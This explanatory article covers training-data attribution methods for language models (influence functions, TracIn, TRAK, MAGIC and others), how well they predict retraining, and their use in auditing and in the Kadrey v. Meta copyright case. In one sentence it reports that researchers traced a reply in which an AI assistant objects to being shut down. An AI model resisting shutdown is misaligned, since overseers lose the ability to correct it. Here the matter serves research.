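### Attributing the ability to groups

An obvious reply is that the regulator should stop assessing corpora one at a time. If A and B overlap, the regulator can treat them as one body of virology papers. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 50 points, as does removing C and D together, so grouping them solves the problem.

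For some purposes, testing the effect of removing a whole group of documents is the right approach. A government deciding whether developers should filter out a class of laboratory protocols needs to know how the capability changes when the whole class is removed, which this test measures directly. It doesn't need to know which publisher's copies mattered.

Choosing the group is difficult. Suppose the regulator groups the licensed protocols with the open-access journals, but the web crawl contains copies of both. Removing the group might not change the score. The regulator could keep adding sources, first the relevant part of the crawl and then the textbooks, until the score fell. By then the group might be "everything in the training data about viruses", which is where anyone would expect the model to have learned about viruses. Making the group more complete makes the claim safer but less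 informative about any particular source.

A group can also be too coarse. Matlin and colleagues note that a broad category may contain both text that raises the score and text that lowers it, which makes the total look small. They describe work by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Leaving out the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Leaving out half of all the documents reduced it by 33 percent, but the model became clearly worse at ordinary text. When the researchers instead picked out small clusters of words, about 2 percent of the total, and trained the model with a penalty for learning them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The penalty is a stronger measure than removal, so the comparison somewhat favors the clusters. It still suggests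 that whole documents were a poor unit, since a harmful phrase could appear in an otherwise harmless page.

An auditor also cannot find a group's effect by adding its members' scores, and has to test the group as a whole. Matlin and colleagues also warn against adding scores. In the table, the sums are 0 and 90, but the true effect is 50 in both cases.

Finally, a group can't be paid or fined. If the owners of A and B have to share a royalty, they still have to decide how to split it. They might use Shapley values, page counts or a contract. The group's contribution determines the total, but the split depends on a bargain or a rule that the parties could have chosen differently.

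### One book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

A court faced the same difficulty when Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors sued Meta. The company had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from "shadow libraries", websites that give away books regardless of copyright, and used them to train its Llama models. The authors argued, among other things, that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing the books as training data.

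In its reply brief, Meta (2025) argued that no market for licensing individual books could form because, according to its expert witness, any one book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". Vanity Fair reported that an expert for Meta said one book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent.

That is evidence about the effect of adding one more book to an enormous collection. It suggests that nobody would have noticed if Meta had left out one novel and kept everything else. If the figure means percentage points, the change would be at most two or three answers on a test as long as the 4,157-question WMDP benchmark. Chance differences between training runs could easily be larger, in which case the measurement could not show whether the book had helped at all.

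The 0.06 percent figure for one book is almost no guide to the effect of many books together. Multiplying doesn't work, since a million books at 0.06 percent each would come to 60,000 percent. Nor do many negligible effects necessarily add up to a negligible one. In the A and B example, removing either archive alone had no effect, yet together they were worth 50 points. The same may be true of books on a much larger scale, with any one of them replaceable by the others. The figure also depends on the choice of test, and standard benchmarks may miss much of what books are good for. There was evidence in the case that training on books helps models handle long passages and write creatively.

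Meta had tested the effect of books as a group. According to dev.ua (2025), citing Business Insider, its researchers replaced some of Llama's training data with books from the shadow library LibGen and retrained the model. This was a mixture replacement in the sense defined above. The court's account is consistent with this report. It says Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether the books were worth training on, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta later trained on the LibGen copies without licences.

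*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) makes the group argument in a footnote, replying that the low value of a single book is irrelevant when publishers can license many at once. It also quotes a 2024 Meta strategy document that proposed approaching only the publishers with the most titles missing from the company's pirated collection. A buyer who thinks this way pays for what a catalogue adds to the data the buyer already has. Once Meta had a free copy of a book, a licensed copy added nothing, so the price depended on which copy came first. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders so that nobody can gain from the order in which data is added.

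Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025 on the ground of fair use, not because one book contributes so little. Fair use permits some copying without permission, and courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he found Meta's purpose "highly transformative", since a model that drafts emails and translates text does something quite different from a novel. He gave little weight to the creative nature of the books, which favoured the authors. He found it reasonable to copy whole books because models learn more from a whole book than from half of one.

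The remaining factor, harm to the market for the books, was the most important. The authors argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their text and that they had lost licence fees. The first argument failed because neither side's expert had got Llama to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. On the second, Chhabria held that the authors had no legal right to the licensing market, whether or not it existed. Any copying could be licensed in theory, so if losing a fee for a transformative use counted as harm, this factor would always favour the copyright owner.

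That holding made the dispute about a single book's value irrelevant to the result, but Chhabria commented on it anyway. He wrote that even if a single book were worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license large numbers of books together, and he found it hard to believe that such a market would not develop.

Chhabria thought that a third theory, market dilution, could often win such cases. Under this theory, a model trained on books might flood the market with competing ones. The authors had barely argued it and had produced no meaningful evidence for it. To test the theory, Chhabria compared the existing situation with a world in which developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books at all, so the question was what those books contributed as a class. Among other things, the authors had failed to show that such training made Llama meaningfully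 better at producing rival books. Neither a figure for one novel nor a ranking of the thirteen authors by influence could have shown this. A comparison like Meta's own experiment with LibGen might have helped, if the researchers had tested the model on writing books.

The ruling binds only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria stressed that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general. The authors' separate claim that Meta distributed their books while downloading them was still pending in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. That claim depends on whether Meta's computers passed copies to other people, not on what Llama learned from the books.

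## How attribution methods estimate contribution

The direct way to measure what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it. Nobody can do this for every document. The web corpus C4, which one of the projects below searched in full, has 365 million passages. At Olmo 3's price of about $2.75 million a run, retraining once per passage would cost about a quadrillion dollars. Most attribution methods instead use calculus to estimate, from a single training run, what retraining would have produced.

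### The influence function

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on a training item *z* when the model's parameters are θ. Training adjusts θ to minimise *J*(θ), the average loss over all *N* items. Koh and Liang considered what happens if one item *z* gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead.

1. At the old minimum, the gradient of *J* is zero. At the new one, the gradients of the two terms cancel out: ∇*J* + ε∇*L* = 0.
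2. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of *J* goes from zero to about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves.
3. So *H*Δ + ε∇*L* ≈ 0, and the shift is Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*.

Removing the item takes away its weight of 1/*N*, so ε = −1/*N* and the predicted shift is (1/*N*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*. Multiplying this by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in the query. If the query is the model's error on some test questions, a positive result means the error would rise without the item, so the item helped.

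A small example shows how close an influence function's estimate comes to the real change. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a loss of ½(*z* − θ)² on each number *z*. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 3. The gradient for the number 6 is θ − *z* = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The influence function predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. In fact, θ falls from 3 to 2, the mean of the remaining numbers, which is a change of −1.

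The formula predicts too small a change because it uses the curvature from all four numbers. Removing the 6 leaves three quarters of that curvature, so the actual change in θ is −0.75 divided by ¾, or −1. With a million numbers, the same error would be one part in a million, so the formula suits removing one item from a large dataset.

Neural networks cause two further problems. Many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient in step 1 isn't zero. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) deal with this by using a variant of the Hessian that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant to it, called damping. The formula then describes a different experiment, in which someone takes the finished model and gives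 one passage more weight, with a penalty for moving far from the model's present parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss large reorganisations during training. If one of those produced an ability, the text that triggered it might get a low score.

### Why the Hessian is the obstacle

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about four million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would take far more work than storing it. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by repeatedly refining an approximation of the product of *H*⁻¹ and the query's gradient. This can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

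Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

1. Ignore the connections between layers of the network, so that each layer has its own smaller table.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight comes from multiplying the signal that enters the weight by the slope of the loss at its output. Treat these two quantities as independent. Two much smaller tables, one for inputs and one for outputs, can then stand in for the layer's table, and the program inverts those.
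3. Use the small tables only to choose the directions in which to measure curvature, and measure the curvature along each direction from data. This corrects some of the error that step 2 introduces.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries. The two small tables have 1 million and 16 million. Using them let Grosse and colleagues study models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. They included only the layers that process each token separately and held the rest of the network fixed.

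The program combines the inverse Hessian with the query's gradient only once per query, then compares the result with the gradient of every candidate passage, which takes most of the compute. Calculating gradients for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. They first kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this discards passages related in meaning and not in wording. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared each passage with all of them at once. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the corpus.

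### Comparing gradients: TracIn, TRAK and TrackStar

TracIn does not use the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method through an idealized case in which a model trains on one item at a time. An item's score is the amount the query's loss fell, summed over the steps that trained on that item. The scores of all the items add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the run.

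A small training step on item *z* lowers the query's loss by about η∇*L*(*z*)·∇*q*, where η is the step size, *L*(*z*) is the loss on *z*, and *q* is the query's loss. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when a step that lowers the loss on *z* also lowers the query's loss. A practical version of TracIn adds up these products at a few saved checkpoints and assumes that the model trained on each item once between consecutive checkpoints.

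The choice of checkpoint affects the estimate. On a small image classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because by the end the loss has flattened and its gradients are small. Another weakness, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), is that unusual items with very large gradients get too much credit.

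TracIn can credit training data even when removing that data alone would change nothing. In the earlier example, where archives A and B could each replace the other, TracIn would credit both because the model learned from both. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage. It helps a regulator who wants to know how the model learned, but not one who wants to know whether banning archive A would have made a difference.

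A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, so storing one for every passage is impractical. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. It then treats the network as a linear model that takes these shorter lists as inputs, which makes the influence formula easy to compute. *TRAK* acknowledges that the result depends on how well the linear model approximates the network. Averaging over several trained models or checkpoints improves the result but requires another set of gradients for each.

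TrackStar also compresses gradients, but it is built for pretraining corpora. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes applying it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of C4. TrackStar stores a compressed gradient for every passage, estimates the curvature in one pass over the data, and then compares each new query with all the stored gradients. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. This helps with ranking, but the scores no longer predict how much the model's loss on the query would change.

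These methods usually need at least one extra pass over the training data after training has finished. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids this by saving compressed gradients and curvature statistics during fine-tuning. This lengthened training by 2.6 percent for a one-billion-parameter model and 11.3 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so the slowdown in a full pretraining run could be quite different.

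### Following the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

An influence function ignores when the model trained on a document, but later training can erase an early document's effect. Suppose training on one document shifts the parameters in a direction where the loss has curvature σ. Each later step multiplies that shift by 1 − ησ, where η is the step size. After 50 steps with a step size of 0.1, about half a percent of the shift remains if the curvature is 1, and about 95 percent remains if the curvature is 0.01.

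Unrolling means following each nudge through all the later training steps. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it needs a record of the parameters at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, an approximation that takes less computation. SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each one, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper). Because it uses EK-FAC at every checkpoint, six checkpoints take about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence calculation.

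Within a segment of *K* steps, SOURCE replaces the 1/σ of the influence function with (1 − e^(−η*K*σ))/σ. In steeply curved directions this is almost exactly 1/σ. In flat directions it levels off at η*K*, because training didn't last long enough to move the parameters further. SOURCE can also handle training in stages, by estimating how a pretraining document changed the parameters by the end of pretraining and then how much of that change remained after fine-tuning. An influence function treats the final parameters as the best fit to both datasets at once, which they usually aren't.

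*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope exactly. Its program starts with the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch of data, adds each item's effect on the query through that step to the item's score, and calculates how the query depended on the state one step earlier. Saving every state would take too much disk space, so the program saves a few and recalculates the others. Quirke and colleagues added an option that saves more states and recalculates less. For a run of a million steps, it saves roughly 1,000 states instead of roughly 20.

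MAGIC requires an exactly repeatable training run, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. This lets it estimate how changing the training data would have changed the regulator's particular model, whereas most other methods estimate the average effect across models that the same recipe might produce.

The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an item's weight changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and for those even an exact slope poorly predicts the effect of removing the item. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method can't estimate the contribution of data used in those steps. If a run has already finished with unsuitable settings, an auditor would have to repeat it with different ones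 and would then be studying a slightly different model.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than the versions of TRAK and EK-FAC that Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with. But the total compute MAGIC needs grows with each new query, while TRAK and EK-FAC need about the same amount regardless of the number of queries.

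MAGIC may not save the regulator with three corpora any money. If the model cost as much to train as Olmo 3, one MAGIC query would cost between $8 million and $14 million. Training the model three more times, leaving out a different corpus each time, would cost about $8 million and directly measure the effect of removing each one. MAGIC is more useful when the regulator doesn't know which documents to suspect, because one calculation scores all of them.

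### Learning from many altered models

*Datamodels* (2022) instead trains many models, each on a random part of the data. For each query, it then fits a regression that predicts a model's result from which items the model trained on. Each item's weight in the regression is its score. The method needs no gradients and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it does assume that the effects of different items roughly add up. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which training takes little compute. Training a large language model takes so much more that a regulator could practically use the method only by treating whole corpora as the items.

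The additive assumption can fail badly when corpora overlap. In one case with two archives, the model scored 30 when trained on neither and 80 when trained on either one or both. The best-fitting regression gives each archive 25 points and predicts scores of 42.5 with neither, 67.5 with one and 92.5 with both, so every prediction is wrong by 12.5 points.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) imitates the retrained models instead of training them. It divides the training data into overlapping random subsets and trains a small add-on for each one, keeping the finished model's parameters fixed. Each add-on adjusts the model's internal signals so that the model predicts that subset better, while changing its predictions on other text as little as possible. The method then measures how much each add-on changes the model's predictions on the query.

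The last stage works like testing pooled blood samples. If only a few people are infected, a laboratory can test overlapping pools of samples and identify the infected people with far fewer tests than there are people. In the largest STRIDE experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million training examples, which in theory is about enough to identify 50 influential ones. This works only if few examples matter. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on their queries was spread over many passages, and a virology score built from hundreds of questions probably depends on more than 50 documents. The add-ons are also trained without data from retrained models. They show how the finished model responds when pushed towards some text, which may differ from how a model trained without that text would behave.

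Another method reverses the calculation. The idea is that if training on a passage changes the model's answer, training on the answer should change how well the model predicts the passage. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make an answer the model has written more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank the training passages by how much the loss on each one differs between the two copies. After a one-time estimate of which parameters matter most to the training data, each query needs only two loss calculations per passage.

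Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models, trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and 2 million tokens of literature. The method ranks passages only by the size of the difference, so a passage that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely, which is a serious drawback for an audit.

### Scoring a whole corpus

The regulator wants a score for a collection, and most of these methods calculate it by adding up the scores of its documents. That sum can be inaccurate, as it is for the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3. The influence function correctly predicts that removing the 3 alone won't change the mean, and it predicts a change of −0.75 for removing the 6 alone. Adding these predictions gives −0.75 for removing both. But removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the actual change is −1.5, twice the predicted one.

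*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds terms that account for how removing a group changes the curvature. This improved the predictions for linear models. For a language model, a group's share of the whole corpus can be a misleading guide to how reliable the formula is. The licensed protocols might be a tiny share of all the training text but half of the text on some laboratory technique, and for questions about that technique the formula would be as unreliable as it is when two numbers out of four are removed.

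| Method | Main assumption | What the auditor needs | How the cost grows | Score for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Training reached a minimum, and the change is small | Final parameters and candidate texts | One curvature estimate, then a gradient per text | Sum |
| TracIn | A few checkpoints represent the whole run | Checkpoints, step sizes and texts | A gradient per text at each checkpoint | Sum |
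| TRAK | The network behaves like a linear model | One or more trained models and texts | A gradient per text for each model; extra queries are cheap | Sum |
| TrackStar | As for influence functions; a gradient's direction matters more than its length | Final parameters and texts | In proportion to model size and corpus size; extra queries are cheap | Sum, for ranking only |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment | Checkpoints from each stage and texts | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | Sum |
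| MAGIC | The run is repeatable and smooth | Control of the run, or everything needed to repeat it | Three to five training runs per query | Sum, best for small groups |
| Datamodels | Effects add up | Data, recipe and computing for many runs | One training run per random subset | Sum, or treat each corpus as one item |
| STRIDE | Effects add up, and few texts matter | Final parameters and texts | One add-on per subset; extra queries are cheap | Sum |
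| Bidirectional optimisation | Influence works equally in both directions | Final parameters and texts | Two loss calculations per text for each query | Size of the effect, not its direction |

### Turning a behaviour into a query

Most of these methods need a query that changes smoothly with the parameters. A benchmark score doesn't change smoothly, because it stays the same until the model switches its answer to a question. Auditors therefore use the loss on the correct answer. If training raises the probability of that answer from 30 to 34 percent, the loss falls even if the model still picks a wrong one.

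Grosse and colleagues used the log probability of a whole reply, such as one in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a benchmark, an auditor can average the gradients of all the questions and treat the result as one query, an option included in Quirke and colleagues' software, but the average doesn't show which questions a corpus helped with. The wording of the query also affects the scores. If the correct answer is just the letter B, text that helped the model learn to take multiple-choice tests may score as highly as text that helped it learn virology.

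Some behaviours have no correct answer to measure a loss on. A regulator might want to know what made a model good at planning experiments, and only an expert, or another model acting as a grader, could judge the plans. Quirke and colleagues give a recipe for this, based on a reinforcement learning method called GRPO:

1. Have the model write several answers to the same prompt.
2. Have the grader score each one for how strongly it shows the behaviour.
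3. Subtract the group's average from each score.
4. Use the results to weight the log probabilities of the answers, and add them up to form the query.

If four plans get grades of 9, 7, 2 and 2, the average is 5 and the weights are 4, 2, −3 and −3. Training text then gets credit for making the first two plans more likely or the last two less likely. The method gives no result if all the grades are the same, as they would be if the model refused every request. Any bias in the grader also biases the query. If the grader prefers long plans, the audit will partly trace where the model learned to write at length.

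*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in the model's internal signals associated with a trait such as "evil" or flattery, and uses the strength of the signal in that direction as the query. Scoring 1,000 training examples this way took 1,170 seconds, about the same as an ordinary influence function. A shortcut that measures how strongly each example activates the direction, without using gradients, took 57 seconds. But a text can activate a direction without having taught the model anything, so the shortcut is closer to a search by topic than to an estimate of contribution.

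### When only the finished model is left

If the developer gives the regulator the final parameters and the training data but has deleted the checkpoints, influence functions, TrackStar, STRIDE and bidirectional optimisation still work. TRAK also works with a single model, though less accurately, and TracIn can use the last checkpoint alone, though it may be the least informative one. Quirke and colleagues point out that SOURCE and MAGIC can then be applied only to fine-tuning that the investigators carry out themselves. Losing the checkpoints doesn't affect datamodels, which don't use the finished model's parameters, but the regulator would need the training recipe and the money to run it many times.

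If the training data is missing as well, the regulator can still get the protocols from their publisher and calculate influence scores for them. The formulas accept any text, whether or not the model trained on it. For a text outside the training data, the score estimates how adding it would change the model. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model trained on the protocols, and the regulator would have to prove that separately.

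Post-training also makes attribution harder. Grosse and colleagues took some of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influences on the pretrained model, because their method didn't cover pretraining and fine-tuning together. A regulator who has only the final parameters can't calculate influences on the pretrained model. The gradient of a pretraining document at the final parameters shows how training on the document would affect the model now, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may be quite different from the effect it had during pretraining.

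## How well the estimates predict what retraining shows

An attribution method gives any text a score, even if the score is meaningless. Researchers check the scores with a removal test, in which they delete part of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether its behavior on the query changes as the scores predicted. One deletion is weak evidence, so they usually repeat the test with many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up its documents' scores to predict the change, then compare the prediction with the actual change.

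The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. Suppose an auditor removes four subsets, A, B, C and D, one at a time. The method predicts that removing A will have the largest effect, followed by B, C and D, so the predicted ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Retraining shows that C matters more than B, so the actual ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4. For *n* subsets the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The method put five of the six pairs in the right order.

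The LDS depends only on how the predicted and real effects are ranked. If a method predicted drops of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and the real drops were a hundredth of that, it would still get a perfect LDS. A regulator therefore can't use the score to tell whether the protocols added six points or half a point. The subsets are also usually random, so each contains a little of everything, while a licensed collection is all of one kind. A method that does well on random subsets can still be badly wrong about a collection of overlapping documents.

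### Four methods on one small model

Quirke and colleagues compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, attributed its loss on 50 test passages, and checked the scores against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | Pairs of subsets in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 94% |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 63% |
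| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 59% |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 56% |

The last column converts the LDS assuming the changes follow a bell curve; guessing would score 50 percent. The margins of error on the LDS are 0.04 or less, so all four methods predict better than chance. But a regulator who used EK-FAC to decide which of two subsets mattered more would be wrong about four times in ten. Methods that take more of the training run into account rank higher. MAGIC uses every step, SOURCE uses a few checkpoints, and EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model.

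MAGIC predicts the results of retraining well only when the deletion is small, because it extrapolates from a slope. Ilyas and Engstrom measured an LDS near 1 when they removed a random 1 percent of the data, and a lower LDS when they removed 20 percent. The methods they compared with MAGIC often scored below 0.4.

Because it isn't feasible to retrain a large model 400 times, the software from Quirke and colleagues provides a substitute test that uses invented facts. It measures how high an attribution method ranks the training texts that logically imply an answer. This shows whether the method finds texts that support the answer, but not whether those texts contributed to the model's giving it.

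### Errors that build up over a training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied why methods that follow a training run make errors. They left one item out of one training step, let the rest of the run continue as before, and compared the actual change in the query with the predicted change.

Much of the error came from assuming the wrong training procedure. The existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which also uses momentum from earlier steps and sets a separate step size for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues corrected the formula for this, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test on GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 in another on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

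The remaining error grew with the step size and with the number of training steps after an item was used. The formula treats a curved path as straight at each step, and later steps carry the small errors forward. With the Llama model, a step size twelve times larger cut the corrected method's correlation from 0.67 to 0.28. On small image classifiers, the scores were almost perfect for items used near the end of training and much worse for items used near the start. This is a problem for auditing pretraining, because a great deal of training follows most pretraining documents.

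Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error in each item's score without retraining. On the image classifiers, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors. If it works as well on language models, an auditor could at least tell which scores to ignore. The analysis does not cover MAGIC.

MAGIC also has trouble with long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on models they trained from scratch, so that they could attribute an ability as it formed. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of their training text came from the web, and the other half was computer-generated arithmetic, with single operations and two-step problems in several orders, but never an addition followed by a multiplication. The test was 200 problems of that missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying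 the result by 3. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of them, while the larger model trained with it solved all 200 after a third of its 3 billion training tokens.

Over the full training run of the smaller model, about 45 percent of MAGIC's scores came out as infinite or undefined. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step. At that rate, 20,000 steps multiply it by about 10³⁹, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, and this run had 30,518 steps.

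Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the gradient and repeated the calculation. This made every score a usable number, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure is based on 12 retrainings, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a modest relationship. They also tried to make training smoother by adding damping, but the damped models never learned to solve any problems.

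The estimates predicted the results of retraining far better over short periods of training. Lee and colleagues took a saved checkpoint, trained it for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points in the larger model's training, from before it could solve any problems to when it could solve 174. At each point they retrained 48 times, leaving out a different 1 percent of the text each time. The LDS was 0.99 at three points and 0.86 at the other, where the model had just begun to solve problems.

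They also tried a much simpler method, which compares each text's gradient with the query's gradient at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS never rose above 0.21. Yet its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful text and web pages among the most harmful. An auditor who checked only whether the rankings made sense would probably have accepted them.

The LDS fell quickly as the periods got longer. On the smaller model, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200, and −0.08 for 400. Using less text per step also lowered it, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

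A period of 100 steps covered about 13 million tokens of new text, less than half a percent of what the larger model trained on. An auditor can't combine the scores from many such periods to explain the whole run, because they don't account for how later training changes each period's effects. The scores also explain only small falls in the loss. The number of problems solved barely changed within a period, and accuracy jumped later.

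Attribution estimates can score almost perfectly for one stage of training and still miss an important cause in an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues gave the same 800 steps of arithmetic training to two models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 of 200 problems, while the other solved 26. Estimates for short periods within the arithmetic stage had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but they did not account for the effect of pretraining on code.

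### Single documents and whole families

Lee and colleagues scored their training text in blocks of 512 tokens. When they repeated the attribution on the same blocks with a different optimizer, batch size or damping, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Changing the random seed had much the same effect, and the lists of top-ranked blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

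Two contradictory rankings of the training documents can both be correct, because each describes its own training run. A document may have helped one model learn a skill without helping another model trained on the same data. A ranking that applies to only one run could still be acceptable to a regulator investigating a single released model, if the developer can repeat that run exactly. It would be a poor basis for deciding which documents to keep out of the next model.

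Patterns across whole families of data were much more stable. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, bare facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The table gives the results for the larger model when it had just begun to solve problems. In the middle columns, 1 means that a family appears among the top-scoring or bottom-scoring 5 percent of blocks in proportion to its share of the data.

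| Family | Presence among the most helpful blocks | Presence among the most harmful blocks | Problems solved after deletion (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Bare facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and bare facts were common at both ends of the ranking. Some of their blocks lowered the loss a lot, others raised it a lot, and the average was close to zero. So an auditor who found that nearly all of the hundred most helpful documents came from the laboratory protocols could be wrong to conclude that the protocols helped overall, because there might be just as many protocols among the hundred most harmful.

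Deleting a family of training data measures its overall effect. Lee and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint, leaving out one family at a time and using three random seeds for each. The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order as in the column for helpful blocks, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The small losses from deleting code or descriptions could also be due to chance.

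Deleting the worked examples had the largest effect, leaving the model unable to solve any problems, but this result is also the hardest to interpret because worked examples were the only family in the same format as the test. These models were very sensitive to format, and some solved up to 99 percent of a set of problems in one notation but at most 2 percent of the same problems in plain English. Deleting the worked examples may therefore have removed the model's familiarity with the test format as well as some of its arithmetic ability. A regulator who deleted a set of multiple-choice biology questions could run into the same problem. The bare facts provide better evidence because they shared neither the test's format nor its two-step structure, and the model still solved 22 fewer problems without them than after random deletion.

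Part of that loss may come from training on a smaller share of arithmetic. Deleting any of the arithmetic families reduced arithmetic from 50 to 43 percent of the remaining text, while random deletion left it at 50 percent. Deleting web text raised it to 57 percent, which could explain the better score in that row. Comparing the arithmetic families with one another avoids this problem, because deleting any of them leaves the same share of arithmetic.

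Lee and colleagues also gave each arithmetic family the same number of tokens and its own set of problems. Real journals, web pages and protocols differ greatly in size and repeat one another's content, so their patterns might be less stable.

### Twelve methods, different answers

An auditor who can't afford retraining might run several attribution methods and hope that the results agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned each of seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. They then used every method to score 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

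The methods fall into four groups by what they compare: gradients, the model's internal signals, embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent a text's meaning), or shared words. Methods from different groups mostly produced unrelated rankings, with little difference between models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, which is an easier task. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods in the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 65 percent only between shared words and embeddings.

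The gradient methods also disagreed with each other. Rankings from plain gradient comparison and from an influence function had almost no correlation on average, but one method's scores predicted the other's choices between pairs fairly well. Both results could hold if the two methods often rank the same documents in opposite orders, because the prediction task fits a separate weight for each query and a negative weight reverses the order. In an audit, opposite orders would mean opposite conclusions about whether a document helped or hurt.

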